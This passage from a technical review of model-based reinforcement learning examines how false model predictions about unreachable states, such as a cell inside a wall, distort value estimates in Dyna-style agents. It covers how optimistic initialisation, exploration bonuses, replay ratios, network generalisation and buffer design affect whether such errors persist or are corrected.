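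Schaul and colleagues describe a related weakness in replay. Always choosing the transition with the largest error makes an agent sensitive to noise, and bootstrapping can make this worse because errors in the estimates add more noise. Transitions with a high initial error also keep coming up. Random selection reduces the problem by giving every transition some chance of an update.

Prioritisation can inflate values even if every transition is real. In *Investigating the Interplay of Prioritized Replay and Generalization*, Panahi, Patterson and colleagues (2024) used a chain of 50 states with a reward only at the far end. With a simple form of prioritised replay, the error in the value estimates rose early in training before it fell when they used a neural network, but did not rise when they used a table. They suggest as a possible explanation that the agent replayed the rewarded step too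 often, so the network overestimated nearby states, which produced new errors and more replay. The rise was smaller when they computed the targets from an older copy of the network and refreshed that copy less often, which supports their view that bootstrapping was part of the cause.

### When the predicted state has a low value

If $u$ is 0 in the corridor, the agent's behaviour doesn't change, because it had no reason to step West from cell 1. A low value does harm when the false prediction is about a step on a good route. Suppose the model instead predicts that East from cell 3 leads to a non-existent state with a value of 0. The target for that step is then 0 rather than 0.81. If cell 3 also had a side door to a longer route worth 0.5, planning would lead the agent to take the detour.

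Aminmansour and colleagues point out that low hallucinated values can make an agent avoid certain actions, which also affects what the model can learn later. *Maxmin Q-learning* (2020) describes the same risk for underestimates in general, which can keep an agent from discovering that a region is valuable. Its experiments also include cases where overestimates helped by leading the agent to a region that turned out to be good.

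Errors in the predicted reward can also make targets too low. *A Forensic Analysis of Synthetic Data in RL* examines a task where a simulated humanoid learns to stand. The real rewards lay between 0 and 1, and many were well above 0, but the model predicted rewards close to 0. Because most of the value network's training data were simulated, its value estimates fell and the policy stayed no better than a random one. The researchers then rescaled the model's training targets so that reward and movement counted equally. The reward predictions became accurate, the value estimates rose, and the agent began to improve. The error here came from $\hat{r}-r$, which can make a target wrong even when the model predicts the next state correctly.

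## What optimistic starting values add

In the corridor, the harm depended on $u$, the estimate for the cell behind the wall. If the agent stores its values in a table, $u$ is the number the designer entered before training began. Designers often choose a high number because it makes the agent explore.

### How optimism wears off in a table

*Optimistic Exploration Even with a Pessimistic Initialisation* (Rashid, Peng and colleagues, 2020) gives an example of the problem that high starting values solve. An agent has one state and two actions, which earn rewards of 0.1 and 1. If both estimates start at 0, the first choice is random. If the agent picks the worse action, that action's estimate rises above 0, and an agent that always takes the action with the highest estimate will never try the better one.

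Now suppose both estimates start at 2, with a step size of 0.5 and episodes that end after one action. The agent tries the worse action and its estimate drops to 1.05. The better action's estimate is still 2, so the agent switches to it. After five tries, that estimate has fallen to 1.03, just below 1.05, so the agent tries the worse action again. Its estimate falls to 0.575, and from then on the agent always takes the better action. This method is called optimistic initialisation. Each try reduces the optimism, so it lasts only where the agent has little experience.

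Brafman and Tennenholtz (2002) formally justified this kind of optimism in *R-max*. Their agent plans with a table of transitions. At first, every entry gives the largest possible reward, $R_{\max}$, and leads to a fictitious state where the agent would collect $R_{\max}$ forever. Once the agent has tried an action in a state often enough, it replaces that entry with the frequencies it has observed. Brafman and Tennenholtz prove that, over a long enough stretch of steps, the agent either earns close to the best possible average reward or has a good chance of trying an entry it does not yet know. The number of entries is finite, so exploration must end.

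Even-Dar and Mansour (2001), in *Convergence of Optimistic and Incremental Q-Learning*, proved a similar result for Q-learning without a model. After $n$ updates with step sizes $\alpha_1,\dots,\alpha_n$, an estimate that started at $Q_0$ equals

$$Q_n=\beta_n Q_0+(1-\beta_n)\,\bar{y},\qquad \beta_n=\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-\alpha_i)$$

where $\bar{y}$ is a weighted average of the targets so far. The factor $\beta_n$ is the share of the starting value that remains. No state can be worth more than $V_{\max}=R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, and Even-Dar and Mansour start every estimate at $V_{\max}/\beta_T$. An estimate then stays at or above $V_{\max}$ for its first $T$ updates, whatever the targets are. With a large enough $T$, an agent that always takes the action with the highest estimate very probably ends up with a nearly optimal policy, even though it never acts at random.

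With a constant step size of 0.1 and $T=20$, these starting values would be about eight times $V_{\max}$. *ReversedQ* (2026) criticises a smaller excess in a recent algorithm, which periodically resets some of its estimates to twice the most the agent could still earn. Halving the reset value to match that limit had a large effect on how fast the agent learned.

### The starting value behind the wall

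Even-Dar and Mansour assume that the agent can get from every state to every other. Brafman and Tennenholtz don't require this, but they consider their results interesting mainly for environments where it holds. A state inside a wall violates the assumption because the agent can't reach it. The agent makes no real updates there, so $n$ stays at 0, $\beta_0$ is 1 and the whole starting value remains. Everywhere else, the agent's visits gradually reduce the optimism.

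The table shows the result in the five-cell corridor after the estimates for the real cells have settled, assuming planning doesn't change the value behind the wall.

| Starting value | Simulated target for West in cell 1 | Cells from which the agent heads for the wall |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | None |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | None |
| 1 | 0.9 | 1 and 2 |
| 10 | 9 | All five |

Starting values of 0 and 0.5 harmlessly underestimate the step West, whose correct value is 0.5905, but a starting value of 1 overestimates it and misleads the agent. The lowest starting value that is optimistic throughout the corridor is 1, because stepping into the goal from cell 5 is worth 1. To guarantee optimism, a designer who knew only that no reward exceeds 1 would have to use $V_{\max}$, which is 10 when $\gamma=0.9$.

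An intermediate starting value doesn't help either, because no single value is both optimistic about every real move and harmless at the wall. The highest harmless value is 0.729, and East is worth more than that in cells 3, 4 and 5.

Brafman and Tennenholtz's agent has an unreachable state in its model by design, and values it as highly as possible. This fictitious state is harmless because the agent deletes the transitions that lead to it. After enough bumps into the wall, the entry for West from cell 1 becomes "stay in cell 1", and the fictitious state no longer affects that move. Their proof relies on this correction because it requires the model to be nearly right about every entry the agent has tried often enough. If a neural network still predicts a step into the wall after many bumps, the agent can keep walking into it, neither earning a good reward nor trying anything new.

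### Why high starting values fade in a neural network

Neural networks usually start with outputs near zero. If all rewards are zero or positive, zero is the lowest value a state can have, so Rashid and colleagues call this a pessimistic initialisation. A designer can easily make the initial outputs high by raising the bias of the network's final layer, a constant that the network adds to every output. But training on visited states then also changes the estimates for unvisited ones.

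Rashid and colleagues showed the effect on a simple curve-fitting task. They set the final bias of ten networks to 3 and trained them on a few points. Away from those points, the outputs did not stay at 3 and differed greatly between networks. In reinforcement learning, starting with a bias of 1 helped an agent considerably in a chain of 100 states with the main reward at the far end. Raising the bias made hardly any difference in a maze that the agent saw as an image.

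A hallucinated state's high starting value may therefore fall even though the agent never visits the state. The fall would come from updates to other states and might not bring the estimate close to a harmless level. In a table, the designer at least knows what $u$ is.

### Bonuses based on visit counts

Rashid and colleagues' remedy takes the optimism out of the network. Their agent counts how often it has taken action $a$ in state $s$, written $N(s,a)$, and adds a bonus to the network's estimate:

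$$Q^{+}(s,a)=Q(s,a)+\frac{C}{(N(s,a)+1)^{M}}$$

The constant $C$ sets the size of the bonus and $M$ how quickly it shrinks. With $C=10$ and $M=2$, the bonus is 10 for an untried action, 2.5 after one try and 0.1 after nine. The agent picks the action with the highest $Q^{+}$, which encourages it to try new actions in its current state. It also uses $Q^{+}$ in the learning target. In one-step form, and without a further bonus that the agent adds to the reward, the target is

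$$r+\gamma\max_{a'}\left[Q(s',a')+\frac{C}{(N(s',a')+1)^{M}}\right]$$

This second use draws the agent back to states where it has not yet tried every action. In the maze, the full method reached the goal, unlike the rival methods. A version that used the bonus only when choosing actions also reached it, but with less stable results. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game with very rare rewards, the full method reliably explored 12 rooms, significantly more than the other methods.

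The agent in these experiments had no transition model, so every next state in its targets was real. What the bonus would do in a Dyna agent follows from the formula. This is a derivation, not a result that Rashid and colleagues report. Suppose the model predicts an unreachable state $\hat{s}$ where the agent would really arrive in $s'$, and the agent has taken each action in $s'$ $n$ times. All counts at $\hat{s}$ are 0 and stay 0, so every action there keeps the full bonus $C$. The error in the planning target becomes

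$$\gamma\left[V(\hat{s})-V(s')\right]+\gamma C\left[1-\frac{1}{(n+1)^{M}}\right]$$

The first term is the error from the previous section. The second is 0 at the start, when the agent has visited neither state, and grows towards $\gamma C$ as the agent visits $s'$ more. To make new actions look attractive, Rashid and colleagues suggest $C=1/(1-\gamma)$ when no reward exceeds 1. In the corridor that gives $C=10$, and with $M=2$ the second term reaches 8.9 after nine visits. The agent would head for the wall even if the network's estimate for the cell behind it were 0.

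The bonus for the spot inside the wall could shrink, depending on how the agent counts visits. In environments with too many states to list, Rashid and colleagues' agent groups similar states and counts visits to each group. If the spot were grouped with the floor beside it, its bonus would shrink as the agent walked on that floor. Counting simulated visits would also shrink its bonus, but it would do the same for reachable states that the agent has only simulated, and the bonus is meant to make the agent visit those states.

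### Keeping the bonus out of the value estimates

Two methods from 2026 keep the bonus separate from the agent's main value estimates. In Wahab, Kumaraswamy and White (2026), *Value Bonuses using Ensemble Errors for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, the agent takes the action with the highest sum $q(s,a)+b(s,a)$, but the target for $q$ leaves out the bonus $b$. To compute $b$, the agent trains several networks to match fixed random value functions and takes the largest error among them. These errors are high for actions the agent has never tried and shrink as it tries them. A bonus added to the reward doesn't encourage a first try in this way, because the agent receives it only after taking the action. The method outperformed two approaches that add bonuses to the reward on several classic exploration problems.

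With this separation, a false prediction would not carry the bonus into $q$. It could still affect $b$, because the bonus for an action includes the discounted errors at the next state, as Wahab and colleagues prove. If a Dyna agent also trained these networks on simulated transitions, the step into the wall could keep a high bonus because the networks had never learned about the spot behind it.

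Diaz-Bone, Bagatella and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration*, confirm that optimism in neural networks is fragile. Their agent favours actions whose value it is uncertain about. In a curve-fitting test, two common ways of estimating uncertainty gave low estimates even in the gaps between groups of data points. A third kept the estimates high there by adding a fixed random function that varies over a chosen distance. The agent trains its ordinary value estimates on real rewards alone and uses a separate network to pass uncertainty back from later states. It explored more effectively than strong competing methods, both with and without models. But it learns only from real transitions, as Wahab and colleagues' agent does, so neither experiment tests what happens when a model predicts impossible moves.

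Some agents are optimistic only part of the time, because they act on a value function sampled at random from those that seem plausible. *Bayesian Neural Networks via Dirichlet Process Priors on the Data-Generating Distribution* (2026) describes this as stochastic optimism and argues that a designer needs to know only $R_{\max}$ to set it up. If nothing the agent learned elsewhere narrowed the range of plausible values for a spot inside a wall, some sampled functions would still give that spot a high value, so the agent would head for the wall in some episodes and not in others.

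### Hallucinated values without optimism

Aminmansour and colleagues use optimistic starting values to explain the danger in Borderworld, but their hypothesis doesn't depend on optimistic values. Random starting values can cause the same fault, as the previous section showed with draws between 0.4 and 1.

A network's generalisation can help or harm. In the corridor, values fall by a factor of 0.9 with each cell towards the wall. A network that continued this pattern one cell further would give $u=0.59$, which is harmless. But in a room where the goal lies beyond a doorway in the west wall, two rows north of the agent, values rise towards that wall. Continuing the pattern would then make the step into the wall look exactly as good as the best real move, and any small upward error would make the agent choose it.

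### Optimism about the model

The word "hallucinated" also appears in a method that is optimistic about transitions on purpose. Curi, Berkenkamp and Krause (2020), in *Efficient Model-Based Reinforcement Learning through Optimistic Policy Search and Planning*, use a model that gives a prediction $\mu(s,a)$ and a measure of its own uncertainty, $\sigma(s,a)$. While planning, the agent may choose any next state of the form

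$$\tilde{s}=\mu(s,a)+\beta\,\sigma(s,a)\,\eta,\qquad \eta\in[-1,1]$$

with a separate $\eta$ for each dimension of the state. The constant $\beta$ sets how wide the range is. Curi and colleagues call $\eta$ a hallucinated control, because the agent plans as if it could decide how its uncertainty will turn out. *Efficient Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Through Optimistic Thompson Sampling* (2024) implements the idea by drawing several next states from the range and keeping the one with the highest reward.

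Suppose the model predicts that a step West from column 1 ends somewhere between columns 0 and 1. The agent may plan as if it will reach column 0, so it tries the step and hits the wall. If the model learns from the bump, the predicted range narrows around column 1 and the agent has less reason to try the step again. This optimism wears off because the agent can test it by taking the step. The agent can't test a high value for column 0 itself, because it can't visit column 0.

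In simulation, Curi and colleagues found the method most useful when actions were penalized. With a high enough penalty, only their agent learned to swing a pendulum up to the rewarded region near the top. Without a penalty, ordinary planning did just as well. Their guarantee requires the true next state to lie within the range, and they note that neural networks don't generally meet this condition without recalibration. For example, a network that confidently predicted column 0 would violate it.

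Ordinary model errors may sometimes help exploration by accident. Babaeizadeh, Saffar and colleagues (2020), in *Models, Pixels, and Rewards*, compared five kinds of model on simulated control tasks. On a walking task, one model scored 251 and another 645 when each agent gathered its own data. When both models learned from the same fixed data, the first did better, scoring 731 to the second's 552. Babaeizadeh and colleagues speculate that some errors make an agent optimistic and lead it to better data. They also found a model that predicted high rewards well in unfamiliar states but controlled the agent poorly, probably because it was too optimistic. Their agents searched for good action sequences directly and had no value function, so the errors could not persist in value estimates as they do in Dyna.

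## Why real experience does not correct the value

Visiting a state gradually corrects an optimistic estimate of its value, but the agent in the corridor never visits cell 0. If the values are stored in a table, real steps into the wall can lower the estimate for that step but not $u$, the estimated value of cell 0 behind the wall. $u$ can change only through planning updates that start from cell 0 or, if a neural network computes all the values, through updates to other states.

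### Bumps into the wall

*Towards Characterizing Divergence in Deep Q-Learning* (Achiam, Knight and Abbeel, 2019) shows that if even one state-action pair gets no updates, different starting values can lead to different final values. More exploration can often supply the missing updates, but not for cell 0.

Bumps provide evidence about the step West from cell 1, but in the earlier calculation, with $u=1$ and one simulated update per real one, the estimate $q$ for that step still settled at about 0.82, above the 0.6561 for East. With five simulated updates per real one, it settles at 0.88. These figures hold if every update uses the same small step size, $u$ stays fixed, the model keeps predicting the false step, and West remains the best move in cell 1.

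One simulated step can undo several bumps. Suppose $q$ has fallen to 0.6561 and the step size is 0.1. One more bump lowers $q$ by 0.0066, while one simulated step raises it by 0.0244, nearly four times as much.

The ratio of simulated to real updates is rarely constant in practice. If an agent makes one planning update per real step, on a move chosen at random from the ten in the corridor, it simulates the false step once every ten steps on average. While the agent stands at the wall, bumps outnumber simulations of the false step ten to one. If $q$ starts at 0.9 and the other estimates are correct, about 40 bumps make East the better move. But once the agent walks away, the bumps stop and the planning updates continue. Simulating the false step once is then enough to make West the preferred move in cell 1 again.

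Szlak and Shamir (2021), in *Replay For Safety*, prove a related result for agents that mix new transitions with stored ones. If the proportions in the mix converge, the step sizes shrink suitably and the agent keeps trying every action, Q-learning converges to the correct values for an environment where each outcome is as likely as it is in the mix. They deliberately replayed bad outcomes more often than they occurred to train an agent to keep farther from the edge of a cliff.

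Their stored transitions were all real, but the same averaging applies to the corridor. With equal numbers of simulated and real updates, the agent in the blended corridor passes through the wall on half of its attempts and reaches a place worth $u$. The best policy from cell 1 of that corridor is to keep walking into the wall. More real experience doesn't change this if the number of simulated updates grows in proportion.

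A designer can give real transitions more weight. Di Castro Shashua, Di Castro and Mannor (2021), in *Sim and Real*, store real and simulated transitions separately and choose how often the agent learns from each, regardless of how fast they arrive. They prove convergence for a method with linear value estimates, but they assume that the agent can get from any state to any other in both environments, which is false for a spot inside a wall. In the corridor, the weight needed depends on $u$. The limit for simulated updates of the false step was about 21% of the total with $u=1$, but it is less than 0.8% with $u=10$, so low that planning would hardly speed up learning.

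*A Forensic Analysis of Synthetic Data in RL* recounts an earlier study of Model-Based Policy Optimization on simulated control tasks. In the tasks where the method failed, adding any amount of simulated data made the policy collapse. The paper traces these failures partly to the reward errors described earlier, and does not examine unreachable states.

### Planning from inside the wall

The original Dyna-Q starts every planning update from a state the agent has observed, so the value stored for $u$ in a table never changes. Some designs with longer rollouts also update the values of the simulated states they pass through.

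Suppose the model predicts that every move from inside the wall leads to another spot inside it, with no reward. If all spots inside the wall have the value $u$, each one's target is $0.9u$. A full sweep moves each estimate all the way to its target, so it multiplies these values by 0.9. The agent in cell 1 stops preferring the wall when $u$ falls below 0.729, which takes 4 sweeps from a starting value of 1 and 25 from a starting value of 10. With a step size of 0.1, each sweep removes only 1% of the value, and $u$ takes 261 sweeps to fall below 0.729 from 10.

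A higher discount factor slows the decay. With $\gamma=0.99$, the highest possible value is 100 if no reward exceeds 1. Lowering $u$ from 100 to a harmless level would take 462 full sweeps.

Planning may also visit the region too rarely. Aminmansour and colleagues found that two of the three designs that misled their agents in Borderworld lowered the border values, but too slowly. They conclude that the agent may eventually stop pursuing these values but will perform very badly until then.

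Their planning queue limits how much a rollout can correct. By default, it halves a transition's priority for each simulated step and drops transitions whose priority is below 0.01. While the border values are still at their initial 1, an update inside the border has an error of 0.1. If a rollout enters the border on its first simulated step, its priority is 0.025 after the second step, 0.0125 after the third and 0.00625 after the fourth, so it makes at most three updates inside the border before the queue drops it.

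The model may also predict ways out of the wall. If it predicts that East from cell 0 leads back to cell 1, planning eventually brings $u$ down to 0.59, which is harmless. But suppose a wall one cell thick separates the agent from the goal, and the real way round takes ten steps. That route has a value of 0.9⁹, or about 0.39. If the model ignores the wall, it predicts that the agent can step into the wall and then straight into the goal. Planning then moves the value of the wall cell to 1, whatever its starting value, and the estimated value of stepping into the wall becomes 0.9. More planning makes the estimates less accurate here because it fits them more closely to an incorrect model.

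### Rewards for states that cannot occur

The decay to zero also depends on the predicted rewards. If the model predicts a reward $\hat r$ for every step inside the closed region, the values there settle where $u=\hat r+\gamma u$, which gives

$$u=\frac{\hat r}{1-\gamma}$$

With $\gamma=0.9$, a false reward of 0.1 per step keeps $u$ at 1. Planning would raise $u$ to this level even if it started at 0. Any false reward above 0.073 draws the agent in cell 1 towards the wall. With $\gamma=0.99$, this threshold falls to about 0.0097, less than 1% of the reward at the goal.

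No real transition shows what reward the model should predict for an impossible state. Talvitie points out that a reward function could assign any reward to such a state and still be right about every state the agent can reach. The best reward to assign depends on what the state stands for in the model's predictions.

In Talvitie's Shooter game, the player loses 1 point for firing and gains 10 for hitting a target or 20 for hitting a bullseye. In one experiment, the model predicted each pixel from too small an area of the previous image to get the shape of an explosion right. The hand-written reward function detected hits by matching the exact image of an explosion. It was correct on every real image, but it missed the distorted explosions in the model's rollouts, and planning failed. For planning, the reward function should still give 20 points for a distorted bullseye explosion.

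Talvitie's solution extends hallucinated replay to rewards. The reward model learns to predict the real reward at each step from the simulated state at that step. Its error over a rollout of $T$ steps is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\gamma^{t-1}\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\big|R(s_t,a_t)-\hat R(z_t,a_t)\big|\Big]$$

where $s_t$ is the real state and $z_t$ the simulated one. Talvitie proves that this sum limits the average error in the values the model gives to the policy used in the rollouts. The proof requires a deterministic environment and actions chosen without regard to the current state, such as random ones. The sum contains no penalty for an impossible $z_t$, so a rollout can pass through impossible states and still give accurate values.

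In the Shooter experiment, planning with reward models trained this way performed nearly as well as planning with a perfect model. The planner added up rewards over 20-step rollouts and had no value function, so the result shows how to handle false rewards but not arbitrary starting values.

In the corridor, this training would teach the reward model that steps inside the wall earn nothing, because the real agent earns nothing when it bumps into the wall. It could also introduce a new error. After a bump, the simulated agent is in cell 0 and the real one is in cell 1. If both then walk East, the simulated agent is leaving cell 4 when the real one enters the goal. The reward model would then learn that East from cell 4 earns 1, although it really earns nothing.

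### What a network infers from neighbouring states

In a neural network, an update to one estimate shifts others. Achiam and colleagues write the change at another pair $(\bar s,\bar a)$, for a small step size, as

$$\Delta Q(\bar s,\bar a)\approx\alpha\,k(\bar s,\bar a;s,a)\,\delta,\qquad k(\bar s,\bar a;s,a)=\nabla Q(\bar s,\bar a)\cdot\nabla Q(s,a)$$

The gradient $\nabla Q$ lists how much each weight affects an estimate, so $k$ is large when the same weights affect both estimates. If $Q$ is a table, $k$ is 1 for the updated pair and 0 for all others.

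Bumps lower $q$, and the network carries part of each fall over to $u$, the value behind the wall. But simulated steps raise the same estimate, and the network carries the same proportion of each rise over to $u$. If $u$ changes by $c$ whenever these updates change $q$ by 1, then $u-cq$ stays constant, so $u$ settles when $q$ does, and further bumps do not correct it. The table shows where the two values settle with one simulated step per bump, if $c$ is constant and no other updates interfere.

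| Link $c$ | $q$, starting from 0.59 | $u$, starting from 1 | $q$, starting from 1 | $u$, starting from 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, as in a table | 0.82 | 1 | 0.82 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.98 | 1.19 | 0.69 | 0.85 |
| 1 | 1.84 | 2.25 | 0.54 | 0.54 |

In the left columns, the agent has learned the correct value of the step before planning begins. The simulated target is higher than $q$, so planning raises $q$, and $u$ rises with it, which raises the target again. In the right columns, both values start equally high and fall together. With a complete link, East becomes the better move and real experience has corrected the hallucinated value. With a link of 0.5, $q$ stays just above 0.6561 and the agent in cell 1 still walks into the wall. Generalisation can therefore correct the value or make it worse, depending on the order in which the agent learns.

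If $c$ exceeds 1.22, the two values in this example have no stable balance, and those on the left rise without limit. Yue, Lu and colleagues (2023) call this process self-excitation in *Understanding, Predicting and Better Resolving Q-Value Divergence in Offline-RL*. They studied offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from a fixed set of transitions and can't test its estimates by acting. For a single transition, self-excitation starts when an update raises the target more than the estimate. In one run, they used 50 training steps to correctly predict that the network would break down at step 605.

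Other updates would change the figures in the table. When a network update raises $q$, it also raises the estimates for nearby moves, and updates on correct transitions then lower those estimates again. Achiam and colleagues give a condition that guarantees linear value estimates converge despite such links. With $\gamma=0.9$, an estimate's links to all others, weighted by how often each gets updates, must add up to no more than about 5% of its link to itself. They call the condition extremely restrictive. It also requires updates at every state-action pair, and the spot inside the wall gets none, so the condition fails here.

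Updates to simulated states can also disturb the values of real states through generalisation. Aminmansour and colleagues argue that this is less dangerous than updating a familiar state towards a hallucinated value. When a simulated state is far from anything the agent has visited, a flexible enough network can fit the new target without changing the values of visited states. When the agent updates a familiar state towards a hallucinated value, the target conflicts with what the agent has learned there from real transitions. The network can't fit both, so its estimates change for states the agent relies on.

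The argument depends on the network's ability to change values in one region without changing them in another. In the paper's own benchmark experiments, the agents computed values as weighted sums of 200 features from a frozen network. An update at a simulated state adjusts the weights in this sum, which also determine the values of real states, and the agent can't create new features to keep the two apart. A spot just inside a wall is also close to visited states, since it lies one cell from the floor.

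Distance doesn't guarantee a weak link either. Yue and colleagues measured the links in a simple network with two inputs and 10,000 hidden units. When an update changed the output at the point (0.1, 0.2), the output at (4, 4) changed about 4.5 times as much. Suppose (0.1, 0.2) is the familiar point and (4, 4) the distant one. Links are symmetric, so an error at the distant point would shift the familiar output about 4.5 times as much as an equally large error at the familiar point. But the distant output would move much further. The familiar output would move at most 22% as far, which gives some support to the argument of Aminmansour and colleagues.

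Yue and colleagues made the links more local with layer normalisation, which rescales the signals within each layer to a common average and spread. Each update then had the most influence at the updated point and less influence farther away. Across nine simulated walking and running tasks, with 1% of the usual data, this change raised one method's total score from about 50 to about 300. But a network with local links behaves more like a table, so updates on the floor are less likely to either inflate or correct the value behind the wall.

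Layer normalisation also fails to correct the targets. *A Forensic Analysis of Synthetic Data in RL* describes failed control tasks in which some value estimates fell to around −100 million. Layer normalisation removed most of these extremes, but the estimates often settled near zero instead, and the agent still did no better than one that learned without a model.

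## Why new data may not repair the model

Every bump into the wall is also a training example for the model. Once the model learns that a step West from cell 1 ends in cell 1, its predictions no longer lead into the wall. The value behind the wall is still wrong, but no target uses it. A high hallucinated value also draws the agent to cell 1, the only place where it can collect these examples. The error therefore sometimes corrects itself.

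### The blocking maze and the shortcut maze

Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's reinforcement learning textbook contrasts two mazes, both reprinted in a university course sheet, *Worksheet 9* (2019). In the blocking maze, as in Rawat's maze, the only opening in a barrier moves to the other end after 1,000 steps. The Dyna-Q agent's table still contains the old route, so the agent walks to the closed gap and bumps into the barrier. The bump overwrites the false entry, planning lowers the values of the moves that led there, and the agent eventually finds the new route, having earned nothing in the meantime. The agent discovers the error because the table is too optimistic about the gap, which leads the agent to try it.

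In the shortcut maze, a Dyna-Q agent first learned to go around the left end of the barrier. After 3,000 steps, a shorter route opened on the right, while the old one stayed open. The agent never switched to the shortcut in the next 3,000 steps. Its model contained no shortcut, so more planning made it less likely to visit the new gap. Random exploration is little help, because the agent would have to make many exploratory moves in a row. If it explores on 10% of its steps and then picks one of four actions at random, the chance of five particular exploratory moves in a row is about one in 100 million.

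Low hallucinated values can leave an error untested in the same way. In an earlier example, the model wrongly predicted a worthless state east of cell 3, so the agent took a side door instead. With three actions and 10% exploration, the agent would still step East on about one in 30 visits to cell 3, so it would soon collect a counterexample. If the false prediction lay several moves off the agent's usual route, the agent might never collect one.

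### A bonus for neglected actions

Dyna-Q+ gives the agent a reason to check old entries. Mahmood (2020), in *Planning, Learning and Acting*, lists its two changes to Dyna-Q. Planning may include actions that the agent has never tried in a state it has visited, and every planning update adds a bonus to the predicted reward:

$$\hat r+\kappa\sqrt{\tau(s,a)}$$

Here $\tau(s,a)$ is the number of time steps since the agent last took action $a$ in state $s$, and $\kappa$ is a small constant. With $\kappa=0.01$, the bonus is 0.1 after 100 steps and 0.5 after 2,500. Bootstrapping passes the bonus back to earlier states, so the agent may plan a long series of moves to test one neglected action. In the shortcut maze, Dyna-Q+ found the new route, but it also keeps checking actions whose results have not changed.

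In *Exploration Bonuses and Dual Control*, Dayan and Sejnowski derived such bonuses more systematically, from a statistical model of the agent's uncertainty about the world. They compared their method with Dyna in mazes with movable barriers.

An exploration bonus only helps the agent collect evidence. One visit is enough to correct an entry in a table. With a neural network, the bonus would keep sending the agent back to the wall from time to time, whether or not the model learned from hitting it.

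### Evidence that doesn't change the model

New data cannot repair a model that is no longer being updated. Some designs train the model in advance and then hold it fixed, as Holland and colleagues did with one of their Atari networks. The Borderworld model with hand-made errors was also fixed. Aminmansour and colleagues used a model that kept learning in another experiment, which the next section covers.

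A model that does keep learning usually trains on random batches from a large replay buffer, where bumps may be rare. Suppose the buffer holds a million transitions, 100 of which are bumps at one wall. With 256 transitions per batch, only about one batch in 39 contains one of those bumps, so the model can still learn from them, but slowly.

The other transitions in this buffer are old but still accurate. Dreamer is a family of agents that learn a world model and train their policy on its rollouts. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) argues that old data do not harm Dreamer's model, because the environment's dynamics don't depend on which policy collected the data. That argument fails if the environment itself changes. Suppose someone builds a wall where the agent used to walk, and the buffer holds 1,000 old crossings, in which the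 agent moved one cell, and 100 new bumps, in which it didn't move. The prediction with the lowest squared error is a move of 0.91 cells, and even after 1,000 bumps it is still 0.5 cells.

Throwing away the old data creates a different problem, called catastrophic forgetting, in which the network loses what it learned earlier. A network uses the same weights for many states, so training it only on bumps could lead it to predict that a step West never moves the agent.

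Limited capacity can also prevent a repair. Suppose a model can only subtract the same amount $c$ from every column. The best $c$ is the share of West moves in the training data that succeed, which was 0.975 when the data covered all 40 columns evenly. If the agent gets stuck at the wall until half of its stored West moves are bumps, $c$ falls to 0.5. The error at the wall then shrinks from 0.975 to 0.5 cells, but the error in the other 39 columns grows from 0.025 to 0.5 cells. Once the agent leaves, successful moves dominate the new data and $c$ rises again. More data would not have fixed Talvitie's Shooter model either, because its input was a single still image.

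### Tests with a local change

*Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi et al., 2022) tests whether agents can revise one part of a model and keep the rest. Each environment has two targets. In the first phase, one target gives a reward of 4 and the other gives 2, and training episodes start anywhere. In the second phase, the first target's reward drops to 1, but the agent isn't told. Every training episode now starts inside a zone around that target, and the agent can't leave the zone. Test episodes still start anywhere. To pass, the agent must head for the second target from almost everywhere, even though all its new data come from around the first.

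An agent stuck at a wall also gets all its new data from one place. In the test, however, the reward changes while the transitions stay the same, and the agent stays in the zone because the experimenters keep it there, not because of a mistaken value estimate.

Wan and colleagues first tested three agents that stored their models in tables. All three did about equally well in the first phase, but only one adapted in the second. That agent used a one-step model and planned from randomly chosen states. Another updated only the value of its current state, so the lower reward never affected its value estimates outside the zone. The third predicted two steps ahead, and its predictions for the rest of the grid still depended on the policy it had followed in the first phase.

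They then tested PlaNet and DreamerV2, two agents that learn from images, on a simulated arm with two joints, and neither adapted. When DreamerV2 kept all its old data, its model overestimated the reduced reward. In another version, they emptied the buffer when the reward changed and refilled it with 50 episodes of random behaviour. The model then learned the reduced reward correctly, but its reward predictions outside the zone became completely wrong. MuZero had failed an earlier version of the test in 2020.

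A modified Dyna agent with a linear model passed the adaptation test. Each of its features responded to only a small part of the state space, so learning about one region hardly affected the others. A version with neural networks did not adapt well, even with the best settings Wan and colleagues found.

*Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes* (Rahimi-Kalahroudi, Rajendran and colleagues, 2023) changes which transitions the agent discards. An ordinary replay buffer drops its oldest transition when it is full. With local forgetting, the agent finds the stored transitions that start near the new one and, if there are too many, drops the oldest of them. A network trained on early random behaviour measures nearness, placing two states close together if a single action leads from one to the other. New data therefore replace old data from the same region without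 removing data from elsewhere.

With this buffer, PlaNet, DreamerV2 and a Dyna-Q agent with neural networks all performed nearly optimally after the change. With a large ordinary buffer, DreamerV2's model predicted a reward of about 2.5 at the first target, where the true reward was now 1. A network would predict 2.5, the average of the old and new rewards, if half of its stored visits to the target were out of date. With a small ordinary buffer, the model predicted the new reward correctly but forgot the second target.

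The order in which a buffer loses data also matters. In a small grid world, agents with the two largest ordinary buffers nearly reached the best performance after the change, then got worse. For a while, their buffers held enough new data from the zone and some old data from elsewhere, but then the last of the old data dropped out.

Local forgetting might make the model worse near a wall, because the buffer chooses which old transitions to replace by their starting state, whatever the action. If an agent kept walking West into the wall, the failed moves would gradually replace the North, South and East moves stored from that spot, and the model could forget where the other three lead. Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues tested only changes in reward. They note that if the transitions change, the distances between states can change too, so the agent would have to keep relearning which states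 are close.

*Partial Models for Building Adaptive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Alver, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and Precup, 2024) proposes splitting the model into parts. The agent groups states by reward and gives each group its own model or, in a version that uses fewer resources, its own reward predictor within a shared network. When the environment changes, the agent clears the affected group's data and retrains only that group's model or predictor. Both versions adapted much faster than agents with the local-forgetting buffer.

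They also made the test harder by adding noise to the rewards and making the zone slippery in the second phase. The results were similar, but the version that needs less computation freezes everything except one reward predictor after the change. It therefore passed without learning the new transitions, so its success does not show that the method can correct a model that wrongly predicts a step into a wall. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) likewise cautions that a local change in reward is a narrow test of whether an agent can revise its model selectively.

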